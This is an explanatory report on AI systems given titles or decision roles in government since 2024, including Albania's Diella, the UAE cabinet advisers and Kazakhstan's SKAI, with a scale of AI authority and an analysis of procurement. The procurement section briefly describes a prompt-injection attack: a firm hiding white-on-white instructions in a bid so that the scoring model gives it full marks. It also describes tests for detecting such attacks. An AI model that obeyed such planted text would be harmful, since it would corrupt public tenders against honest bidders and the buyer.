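# AI Systems Given Decision or Execution Roles in Government Since 2024

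## What it means for an AI system to hold authority in government

Since 2024, several governments have given artificial intelligence (AI) systems titles or tasks that used to belong to officials. Albania has an AI "minister", Diella, and the United Arab Emirates plans to run half of its government on AI agents. Estonia is developing assistants for its public services, and US federal agencies have adopted chatbots. Some of these systems only answer questions, while others can change a public record or issue a decision that binds a citizen.

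The law ordinarily specifies which person or body holds authority in government. An official grants a permit, a minister signs a regulation, and a citizen who objects knows whose decision to appeal. To judge how much of that authority has passed to software, one needs to know something about how the software works and how a decision becomes binding.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. A chatbot lets users converse with such a model, though older chatbots followed scripts instead. A government chatbot may also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them as well as from its training.

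An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools and records, instead of only answering a question. Researchers have not settled on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI defines an agent by its independence in finishing a task, while Anthropic defines it by the model's control over its own process and tools. A program that follows a fixed script to the end without help could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which work in a loop and change their surroundings as they go, from language models, which turn an input into an output. It also reports that 31 per cent of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government opened by discussing one type of system and then studied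 another.

Suppose a resident who has moved house asks for a new certificate of residence. The agent's software gives the model the request and a list of tools for looking up a person, changing an address and issuing a certificate. The model cannot open the register itself, so it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in details such as an identity number. Ordinary software checks that the agent's account has permission for the call, runs it, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats, with each call recorded in a log, until the certificate is issued or the agent reaches a step it has no permission to take.

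An agent's power over public records therefore depends heavily on its permissions. An agent that can only read the register can prepare a certificate for a clerk, but one that can also write to it can change the address and issue the certificate with no clerk present. When Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance on agents in January 2026, it listed updating databases and starting transactions among the things that set agents apart from earlier AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026).

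Permissions become harder to track once agents pass work to each other. Conventional access control assumes a fixed account holder, an explicit request and an unchanging scope. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that these assumptions fail for agents, which inherit permissions, pass them on and act under authority that expires. On the organisational side, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that delegating a sub-task also means assigning authority and responsibility for it. If a benefits agent asks a second agent to check an applicant's income, the log has to record whose permission the second agent used to open the tax file, so that people can later establish who was entitled to what.

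### Signing and deciding

Formal authority is the power to make a legally binding decision, and it belongs to whoever the law names as the decision-maker. Practical influence is how much a system's output determines the decision, regardless of who signs it. One way to measure this influence is to count how often people accept the output unchanged.

A benefits officer who signed 200 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day would have an average of two minutes and 24 seconds for each, even without a break. If the officer corrected two drafts and signed the other 198 unchanged, the officer would still hold all of the formal authority, but the AI system's draft would have become the decision in 99 per cent of cases. That figure would not prove that the officer had stopped reading, since the drafts might be good. Inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many the officer caught would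 be a better test.

Governments usually address this worry by requiring human review, in which a named person must approve, change or reject an output before it takes effect. But reviewers can start to approve outputs out of habit. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of German law on automated administration, note that the law poses few obstacles to software that only advises officials. They also warn that officials may stop using their legal discretion and accept the software's recommendations uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias.

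The European Court of Justice has treated practical influence as legally decisive in at least one setting. Schufa, a German company, calculates credit scores that banks use when considering loans. EU data protection law prohibits, in principle, significant decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing. Although Schufa did not refuse anybody credit, the Court held that its score counts as an automated decision where it significantly determines the bank's refusal. The case concerned a private company, but the reasoning would seem to apply to an official who routinely follows a score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that the Court replaced an easily applied test, whether a human took part, with the question of how much the human relied on the machine, which a claimant may struggle to prove.

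### The authority scale

The chapters that follow use a five-level scale to compare systems such as a chatbot in one country and a permit system in another. The scale has no standing in law or research. It relies on a distinction between routine acts and discretionary decisions. The result of a routine act follows from fixed conditions, as when an office issues a certificate from a register. In a discretionary decision, the law leaves the decision-maker a choice that needs judgement.

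| Level | What the system does | What remains for a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers | Gives information | Every decision and every action | Tells a resident which form to file |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes a result, a score or a ranking | Making the decision, with the proposal to hand | Marks a tax return for closer inspection |
| 3. Drafts for signature | Writes the complete decision | Approving, changing or rejecting it | Prepares a benefit letter for a caseworker |
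| 4. Executes routine acts | Completes the act, which takes effect at once | Setting the conditions beforehand and handling exceptions | Issues a certificate from a register |
| 5. Decides matters that need judgement | Makes a discretionary decision that takes effect | Correcting it afterwards, if anyone notices | Grants or refuses a hardship exemption |

A person reviews each case at level 3 but not at level 4. The difference between levels 4 and 5 is legal, and the software may look much the same at both. Levels apply to tasks, so one system can answer questions about pensions at level 1 and issue parking permits at level 4. The level also doesn't measure practical influence. The 200 drafts a day are at level 3, but if the officer signs nearly all of them, the system has much of the effect it would have at level 4 or 5.

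Engineers have used such scales for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of control for remotely operated underwater vehicles, from an operator who does everything to a machine that performs the whole task alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the current scales for AI agents back to that work through the levels of driving automation.

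*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only to clear a blockage or approve a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job.

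That argument applies to government too, but the levels fit less well. Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever makes the initial request. In a public service this is often the resident, who has no power to approve the decision, so one can learn little from the user's role about whether an official has looked at the case. The levels also don't account for what the law allows. An agent that prepares a decision and waits for a signature is at the fourth of their five levels but only at the third on the authority scale. Feng and colleagues do recognize that the signature is a weak check, and ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They add that an agent that needs only one simple approval to go ahead poses similar risks to one that needs none.

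### Binding decisions before 2024

Software was taking over official decisions long before language models. German authorities first automated routine mass procedures in finance, social administration and personnel management in the 1960s, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer recount. Since 2017, federal law has expressly recognised decisions made with no human involvement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room for its own assessment that courts review only in part). On the authority scale, Section 35a permits level 4 but not level 5. An automated decision that lacks the required legal basis is unlawful but usually not void, while one that called for discretion may be void.

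The tax code has its own, looser rule. Section 155(4) lets a tax office make or amend an assessment exclusively by automated means, unless something in the case gives reason for an official to handle it. An official steps in if risk-management software flags the return, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer uses a dedicated section of the form to ask for a person. A 2022 Bavarian state law went further, dropping the restrictions of section 35a and instead requiring authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly.

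Agencies use full automation less than the statutes allow. Outside taxation, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few working examples, chiefly motor vehicle registration and the notices that demand the broadcasting fee. German legal scholars also count traffic lights, whose signals bind drivers as administrative orders. A fee notice that software issues alone is still a binding act of the state, so the program that issues it holds more authority than any chatbot that only answers questions, whatever the chatbot's title.

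Fixed rules do not guarantee sound decisions either. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which turned administrative policy into code, with caseworkers often reviewing samples of the output. The failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly or from code that distorted the policy. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. For example, a program that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. An auditor can at least find and read such a rule, but a language model has no single line of code that determines its answer, and its own explanation of the answer may not match what produced it.

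### The case for agents, and the power to refuse

The fullest case for going beyond fixed rules is *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper whose lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. It argues that conventional automation fails when files are incomplete or cases are unusual, as they often are in government work. Agents can read scanned documents and free-text notes, and can work towards a target instead of following a fixed sequence. One example is an agent tasked with approving 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another would handle routine benefit claims from start to finish with over 97 per cent accuracy. Officials would set the targets, supervise the agents and handle the hard cases.

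These figures illustrate goals, not results. The white paper concedes that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), also favourable to agents, warns that governments may invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never grow. But Ilves and colleagues' point about signatures is hard to dismiss. Interns and junior staff already prepare work that a responsible official signs, so the state has long acted through people who hold no formal authority. They ask when an agent's output could count as a legitimate public act, and whether human review sometimes adds cost but no protection.

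Officials can refuse unlawful orders as well as check for errors. A minister who wants to cut off benefits in a district that voted for the opposition needs caseworkers to enter the decisions, and any of them can refuse, delay, or report the order to a court or a newspaper. An AI agent with write permission can enter the decisions on the minister's instruction alone. Designers can build refusals into software, but whoever controls the software may be able to remove them. Ilves and colleagues see a benefit in handing such decisions to agents, because fully logged decisions leave fewer openings for corrupt officials. Both arguments seem right, but they conflict, because the discretion that lets a clerk ask for a bribe also lets a clerk refuse an unlawful order. A log protects against the minister only if someone outside the minister's control can read it and stop the system.

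### Five questions for each system

How much authority a system holds, and how far that authority is under control, comes down to five questions.

1. Which legal instrument created the role? A statute or decree can assign a function to a system. A speech at a launch cannot.
2. What does the system do with no person acting? The answer fixes its level on the authority scale, task by task.
3. Who can override it? An off-switch for the whole system is of little use to a citizen who needs one decision reversed.
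4. Who answers for errors? Scholars use the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine that this person barely controlled.
5. What shows that it runs? Usage figures, an audit, a court file or a decision in a citizen's hands all count for more than an announcement, which may describe a plan in the present tense.

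## AI systems with a title or a seat: Albania, the UAE and Kazakhstan

A title alone does not give software the powers of a minister. A minister can usually vote in cabinet, sign regulations, direct a ministry's staff and speak in parliament. The minister also has to answer questions in parliament, and can lose the post or end up in court over what the ministry does.

Albania, the UAE and Kazakhstan have announced official roles for AI systems. Albania's prime minister referred to a public website's AI assistant as a minister. The UAE's cabinet approved AI advisers for its own use, and a Kazakh state fund announced an AI system as a voting member of its board. Albania's case has gone furthest in public, reaching a ruling by its Constitutional Court.

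### From portal assistant to "virtual minister"

Diella ("sun" in Albanian) began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request official documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the site, built the assistant and launched it in January 2025. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that Microsoft cooperated in the work and that by September Diella had helped users access about one million "digital inquiries and documents".

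That total is hard to interpret because it combines questions with documents. Answering questions is level 1 work on the authority scale. Issuing documents would be level 4 if Diella did it itself, but the portal's ordinary software may have issued them after the assistant pointed users to the right page. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the avatar was still greeting users with simple answers, and that there was no evidence it had a real part in decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist whom DW interviewed, called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Level 1 is therefore the safest rating for the portal work.

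In September 2025, as he formed his fourth government, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister. Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025) reports his claim that the AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free". The promise had appeal in a country that Transparency International ranked 80th of 180 in its corruption index. Choosing between bids often takes judgement, so a system that did what Rama described would be at level 5. As far as anyone outside the government could tell, the software was still the portal assistant.

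### What the decrees did

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by a decree of 12 September 2025 and the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, by a decree of 15 September. The cabinet had 16 members, and DW reported that Diella was not on the list. Begaj instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister.

DW places this wording in Article 2 of the 15 September decree. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reprints the Constitutional Court's statement, which places Article 2 in the 12 September decree and also cites a sentence in Article 1 of the 15 September decree. Both decrees therefore seem to have dealt with the virtual minister.

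The decrees made a person responsible for building and running Diella but gave Diella itself no powers. It could not propose a decision to the cabinet, sign one or issue an instruction to an official. As a minister, Diella has no level on the authority scale because the title came with no task.

### The argument in parliament

Parliament met on 18 September to consider the new government's programme, and Rama played a three-minute video message from the avatar on two large screens. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he told the deputies that the presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, so he gave it some of his own speaking time.

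Opposition deputies banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The vote gave Diella no mandate of its own, because it was on the programme of a cabinet that did not include Diella. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create a second centre of attention. Some opposition deputies disputed the May election result, and in Fuga's view they ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy.

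DW bases the constitutional objection on Article 100 of Albania's constitution, which it reads as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Such a person can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. The article's text mostly deals with how the cabinet works, and makes the cabinet's acts valid only when signed by the prime minister and the minister who proposed them. Article 103 says that anyone eligible to be a deputy may become a minister, which suggests that a minister must be a citizen. No single clause bans software from the post, but together the rules leave it unable to carry out a minister's duties.

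This argument links voting to liability. If a cabinet approves an unlawful contract, prosecutors and voters can ask which ministers supported it. A program could not lose an election, pay damages or go to prison, so if it cast the deciding vote, nobody would be accountable for that vote. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that Albania's data protection and civil service laws only touch on responsibility and do not define who is legally accountable for an AI system's actions. The European Union's AI Act does not yet apply in Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030.

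The government replied through a video of the avatar, whose script said that the constitution refers to duties, accountability and service, and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The government is right that the law can give rights and duties to things that are not human. A limited company, for example, can own property, sign contracts and be sued. But it can do so because it has legal personality under a statute, directors who act for it and assets from which to pay its debts, none of which Diella had.

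A better answer was in the decrees, under which Rama himself had taken responsibility. That addresses much of the worry about accountability, but it undercuts the claim that Diella is a minister, because if Rama answers for everything Diella does, Diella is a tool he uses.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the virtual minister out of both decrees. Bringing such a case takes one-fifth of the 140 deputies, or 28. The 39 argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in statute. They said this encroached on the powers of other state bodies and bypassed the constitutional guarantees for appointing a minister. The Court took up the case on 26 May 2026, rejected the request by a majority on 8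 October and published its full decision on 9 November.

The judges noted that they had no earlier case on AI to follow. They set out the general principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. They then considered whether the decrees fell under any of three kinds of case that Article 131 of the constitution allows the Court to hear.

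The Court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. The judges found no general rule in the contested wording, because it had a legal effect only on the prime minister and created no powers or structures of its own. The Court can also settle disputes over powers between state bodies. The judges observed that whether such a dispute exists does not depend on what the bodies say about it, but the 39 deputies were neither a party to one nor directly harmed by one. Article 131 also lets the Court examine whether the holder of a constitutional office, such as a minister, was eligible for it. The judges concluded that there was no office-holder to examine, whatever words the decrees used.

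Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court's full decision describes Diella, the virtual minister, as an AI program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, and therefore has no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister and which other posts a minister may not hold do not apply to it. Diella is also not a ministry, because it lacks an organisational structure, assets of its own and independent legal responsibility. The Court called it an instrument for processing data in public procurement, which describes its purpose but does not establish that it has processed any tenders.

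The deputies lost, although the Court accepted their central point that Diella is not a minister. If the judges had found that it was one, they could have reviewed its eligibility, and it is hard to see how a program could have passed. The headline of Top Channel's *"Diella" mbetet në qeveri, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve* (2026) says that Diella stays in government, and Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) stresses that the decrees remain in force. That is correct, but the provision that remains in force is about Rama's responsibilities.

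Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as incompatible with the constitution. Their position has some merit, because a presidential decree is an official document, and a citizen who reads about a "virtual minister" in one may reasonably believe that the office exists. But deleting the words would not have changed who held any ministerial power. The drawback of the majority's approach is that it seems to let a government give any program a minister's title, exempt from the eligibility rules, as long as the title carries no power.

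The Court's statement that a technological tool cannot replace public powers may matter more in the long run than the result of the case. If a system ever picked the winner of a contract without a decision by an official, the losing bidder could quote that statement.

### Anila Bisha's suit

Diella has no legal capacity, so anyone with a grievance about it has to sue a person or an institution. The actor Anila Bisha sued the government in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission to create the virtual minister. The government denied misusing her likeness. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), from mid-August, reports the claim and the denial but no judgment.

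A dispute like this may depend on how far an actor's consent extends. Someone who agrees to be the face of a website assistant has not obviously agreed to address parliament for a government, or to appear in its political arguments for years afterwards. A human minister can resign, but a performer whose likeness is used for a virtual minister may have only a contract and the courts to rely on.

### How Rama describes Diella now

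In August 2026, Rama was still publicly treating the avatar as a member of the cabinet. When the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, appeared, he asked Diella what it thought of its colleagues, and the avatar praised her experience in public service. The commentator Lutfi Dervishi, in *Ironia e Lutfi Dervishit* (2026), mocked the exchange as Diella reporting to the boss on its colleagues. The exchange shows how the title can be useful to a prime minister even without legal power. He can present praise or a policy in a second voice that sounds impartial, even though his own government controls what it says.

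Rama gave a more careful account at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, two weeks before the Court ruled. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he called Diella an instrument that Albania had brought into the structure of government. He said that the purpose was not to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that no machine has democratic legitimacy. Every decision that affects the public, he said, must still be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. A year earlier, he had promised that the AI would make all decisions on tenders.

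Others in Albania noticed a change. In a late October 2026 opinion piece, *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella* ("The prime minister is coming to understand what Diella is"), Gëllçi welcomed it as good news at last from the prime minister's office.

Rama now describes Diella's status more modestly, but he still plans to give it more work. On 17 November, eight days after the Court published its decision, he announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would handle a series of procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him looking forward to a time when Diella and Gjoni will have much more control of the process and losing bidders will be able to check its records one by one.

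The test Rama set out at the UN is a good one to apply to Diella. The decrees attach only his name to it. As prime minister, he can answer to parliament for the whole project but can hardly examine one resident's complaint about one document, so in practice that resident needs a named official at the portal. AKSHI employs the people who would know what went wrong. IntelliNews reports that its director and deputy director face charges over tenders that did not include Diella's development.

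### Advisers to the UAE cabinet

The UAE has avoided Albania's constitutional problem by giving AI systems an advisory role. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. An advisory member has no vote, so the title gives the system no additional formal authority. But it could give the system regular access to cabinet papers before ministers decide, which Diella's title did not.

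On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the launch and use of a Cabinet AI Adviser System with 32 specialised assistants. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026), the assistants will analyse policies, legislation, strategies and government systems, assess the likely impact, review international practice and make recommendations. They will also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions and their implementation.

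At the same meeting the cabinet approved a national policy on ecotourism, a subject such assistants might work on in future. One assistant could collect other countries' rules on building in nature reserves while another estimated visitor numbers, and the system could then recommend a limit on hotel permits. The ministers would still have to adopt the limit, reject it or ask for something else, so the system would be at level 2 on the authority scale.

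Following up on decisions is harder to classify. An assistant that tells a minister which departments have missed a deadline is only providing information, but one that writes to the responsible officials and sets a new deadline is directing staff, which is part of a minister's job. The officials may be unable to tell whether the minister has seen the message. If the system can send such instructions without approval, this part of its work belongs at least at level 4, and at level 5 if it also decides which departments deserve more time.

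Even without that power, an adviser can have more practical influence than Diella has had under a grander title. Ministers with a full agenda cannot check every estimate, and the assistants' output would determine which foreign examples and policy effects they consider. If several of the 32 assistants run on the same language model, they may also repeat the same errors, and a minister could mistake agreement between the legal and economic assistants for independent confirmation.

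One could measure this influence by recording ministers' own views before they see the system's advice, then comparing those views with its recommendations. The September approval shows that the cabinet intends to use the system, which is part of a much wider UAE programme of AI assistants in government. It was then too early to know how often ministers would follow the advice or whether their decisions would improve.

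### A vote on a Kazakh board

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its national oil, uranium and railway companies, announced that an AI system named SKAI would join its board of directors with a vote. The board makes decisions about a large amount of public property, though it is not a cabinet. A vote would give SKAI a share of formal authority, which neither Diella nor the UAE's advisers have.

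The legal force of SKAI's vote is doubtful. In 2025, Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allowed only natural persons to be board members. Unless a special rule for the fund overrides this, a resolution needs a majority among the human directors and SKAI's vote is only a recommendation, which would put SKAI at level 2. If the vote does count, SKAI takes part in decisions that need judgement, such as investments, and reaches level 5 whenever its vote decides the result.

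SKAI's vote would decide the outcome less often than the word "vote" suggests. On a hypothetical board of eight people and SKAI that decides by simple majority, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when the people split four to four. If each person voted by tossing a coin, this would happen in 70 of 256 combinations, or about 27 per cent of the time. Real directors agree far more often than that, so the true figure would probably be much lower. Finding out whether SKAI has ever decided an outcome would require board minutes that record each director's vote on each resolution.

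Someone has to give a language model papers and instructions before it can produce a vote, and a different selection of papers might lead to a different vote. If the managers' staff choose what SKAI reads and can change its settings, the managers gain influence over a vote on the board whose main job is to supervise them. The board could reduce this risk by fixing the instructions before each meeting and giving every director the full log. It could also run the same question several times to check that the vote is consistent, which it would not be if the model voted yes in only six runs out of ten.

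Directors generally owe their company duties of care and loyalty, and may have to pay for losses caused by breaching them, but SKAI has no money to do so. The Albanian judges denied that Diella was a ministry, partly because it had no assets or legal responsibility of its own, and the same reasoning would count against a software director. The human directors would presumably remain liable for a bad investment and might have to explain why they followed or ignored SKAI's vote.

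## Awarding public contracts: what Albania planned and what it has built

When Rama presented Diella in September 2025, he promised it would make every decision on public tenders. In a tender, a public body invites firms to compete for a contract. The process involves a long series of decisions, and officials make several of the most important ones before any firm bids.

Albania has good reason to want less corruption in public tenders. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the non-governmental organisation European Movement Albania, reports that prosecutors have brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials and that courts have convicted ten. Albania also fell to 91st of 182 in Transparency International's corruption index for 2025.

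### The steps of a tender

When a health ministry wants to buy ambulances, its officials define the need, for example 40 vehicles by next winter. They write the terms of reference, which describe what the supplier must deliver, and the eligibility rules, which might require a certain turnover or experience with similar contracts. They also set a price ceiling. Firms then submit bids, and staff check their documents, such as tax certificates. A commission scores the valid bids and the ministry awards the contract, but a losing firm can appeal. Once the contract begins, somebody has to check that the ambulances arrive on time with the promised equipment.

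A dishonest official can favour a firm at almost any of these steps. If the official copies the exact dimensions of one manufacturer's van into the terms of reference, only that manufacturer's dealer can meet them. A high turnover requirement keeps out small firms, and a strict document check can disqualify a rival over a missing stamp. The official can also help after the award by accepting cheaper equipment than the contract requires, which lets a favoured firm win with a low price and still make a profit.

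The table compares these steps with two accounts of what AI may do in Albanian tenders. One is Brojka's summary of the 2024 amendments to the public procurement law. The other is Rama's speech of 17 November 2026, which appears in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page on the new procurement model from the government's Media and Information Agency.

| Step | What it settles | Role for AI in the 2024 amendments or Rama's speech |
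|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether to buy, and how much | General promise of help at every step |
| Terms of reference | What the supplier must deliver | Amendments allow help with drafting; Diella would help with technical specifications |
| Eligibility rules | Which firms may bid | Help with drafting the documents |
| Price ceiling | The most the buyer will pay | Diella would help calculate it |
| Bids | What each firm offers | Diella would assemble each firm's file |
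| Document checks | Which bids are valid | The same file would replace certificates |
| Scoring | How the bids rank | Diella would help examine and evaluate them |
| Award | Who gets the contract | A human would decide |
| Appeal | Whether the result stands | Amendments allow automatic suspension and resumption of the tender |
| Contract monitoring | Whether the supplier delivers | Amendments allow AI to monitor performance |

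Rama's assurance that people will keep the decisions is too general to show where they would review the work. A commission that approves a ranking at the end is unlikely to notice that a specification suited only one firm. To catch that, an expert in ambulances would have to review the terms of reference before the ministry published them. Most of the planned work would be at level 2 or 3 on the authority scale, if somebody actually reviews each output.

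The most concrete part of the plan is a virtual file for each business. Rama said the file would draw on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. This could save firms a lot of time and remove some opportunities for officials to demand bribes for certificates. The file hardly requires AI, since ordinary software can look up a company's tax status by its registration number. The main danger is that one wrong entry could exclude a firm from every tender in the country until someone corrects it.

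Calculating price ceilings is harder. A model could estimate a fair price from earlier contracts, but if corrupt officials overpaid by 20 per cent on all of them, the estimate would be about 20 per cent too high. Someone would need to compare the estimate with prices paid abroad or by private buyers.

### How the criteria choose the winner

Even a scoring system free of corruption can only apply the criteria it is given. Suppose bid A costs 100 and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while bid B costs 120 and scores 90. A common formula for the price score divides the lowest price by the bid's price and multiplies by 100, so bid A gets 100 for price and bid B gets 83.3.

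The total depends on how much weight the buyer gives to price. If price counts for 80 per cent, bid A gets 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, and bid B gets 0.8 × 83.3 + 0.2 × 90 = 84.7. If price counts for 40 per cent, the same calculation gives 76 for bid A and 87.3 for bid B.

| Weight of price | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 92.0 | 84.7 | A |
| 64.3 per cent | 85.7 | 85.7 | Tie |
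| 40 per cent | 76.0 | 87.3 | B |

A wins the contract if price is weighted above about 64 per cent, and B wins if it is weighted below that. EU procurement law generally requires buyers to publish the weights in advance, which stops an official from choosing them after opening the bids. But an official who knows the market may already know which firm is cheap and which is good, and can then pick the winner by setting the weights, even if the scoring system applies them correctly.

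A bidder with no chance of winning can also change the result. Suppose price counts for 65 per cent, so that A beats B by 86 to 85.7. A third firm then bids 95 with a quality score of 20. Because this is the new lowest price, the price scores of A and B fall, but A loses more points. B now wins with 83.0 against 82.8 for A, while the third firm gets 72. Sham bids are better known for making a rigged tender look competitive, but under this formula a well-chosen one can also decide the winner. A buyer could prevent this by scoring each price against a fixed amount, such as the published ceiling.

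Scoring quality is the part of the evaluation where a language model would have to exercise judgement. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could suggest guiding questions to evaluators, or help replace labels such as "sufficient" with numbers. That could make evaluators more consistent and help losing firms see where they lost points. But someone still has to decide whether a maintenance plan deserves 60 or 90, and a number can make that decision look more exact than it is.

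Bidders would also learn to tailor their bids to the model. A firm could hide instructions in its bid, such as white text on a white page telling the model to give it full marks. Before using the system in a real tender, the buyer could test for such problems by scoring the same bid several times, removing the firms' names, or inserting hidden instructions, and checking whether the scores change.

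### What the procurement law allows

Albania passed its public procurement law in 2020 and amended it in 2024, the year before Diella appeared. Brojka lists four uses of AI in the amendments:

- helping to draft requests for proposals
- supporting electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of suppliers that new firms can join at any time
- automatically freezing and unfreezing a tender in response to a complaint
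- monitoring how suppliers carry out their contracts

This list does not include scoring bids or choosing a winner. Software ranks bids in electronic auctions, but it uses a formula that the buyer sets beforehand. The amendments therefore seem to provide no clear legal basis for the role that Rama promised in 2025.

Freezing a tender comes closest to a decision made without a person. If the law says that a valid complaint suspends the tender, software can apply that rule at level 4. Unfreezing the tender should be equally routine once the body that handles complaints has ruled. But if the software judged whether the complaint had merit, it would be deciding a legal dispute, which would be level 5.

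Brojka criticises the amendments as permissive and vague. They do not specify which problem AI should solve, how the government should buy and monitor a system, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. They also do not mention the data protection law, although a procurement system would handle much information about firms and their staff. The government published a draft national AI strategy for consultation in August 2025 but had not adopted it when Brojka's paper came out in May 2026.

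In the November speech, Rama said that a few days earlier the government had approved another bill to amend the procurement law, which he presented as the last step in aligning the law with EU directives. If the government wants Diella to do more than assist, that bill would have been an obvious place to specify what Diella may do and who must review its work.

### What exists so far

There is no documented tender that Diella has scored or awarded. It is unlikely to have done either, because Rama said on 17 November 2026, fourteen months after his original promise, that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

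Brojka sent written questions to the Public Procurement Agency and to AKSHI, but AKSHI had not replied by the time the paper appeared. In the answer, as far as Brojka cites it, the procurement agency said its staff receive regular courses on technology, including AI. It was unclear whether these courses cover the use of AI in public administration. Brojka also understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, and described Rama's announcement as close to public relations.

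If that is right, the "Diella" used in procurement may share the portal assistant's name and face but be separate software. Evidence that the assistant works well would then be weak evidence that the tender system does, and a buyer would have to test the tender system separately.

The government's timetable has also been inconsistent. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In October, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted her as saying that its use would start "within the autumn". The headline may have left out the year, or she may have meant a small first step.

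Rama's descriptions of the goal differ too. 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that on 10 November he told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement entirely with AI. A week later in Tirana, according to Gazeta Shqip, he said that decisions would remain with people. The two statements are compatible if "entirely with AI" means that AI assists at every step, but a foreign audience could easily have understood something closer to the original promise.

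Diella introduced the new procurement model at the Tirana event in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. This presentation is its best-documented contribution to procurement so far.

Albania has also set up a Central Purchasing Operator, a less eye-catching change that may matter more. This specialised body plans and runs tenders for ministries, and the 2027 budget discussions included it for the first time. UNOPS, the United Nations agency that handles procurement and projects, agreed in September to give it six months of technical support. Centralising purchases leaves fewer offices where someone can rig a tender, and a small team of specialists may write better specifications than dozens of ministries. But it also makes that team, and any software it uses, a much more valuable target for corruption.

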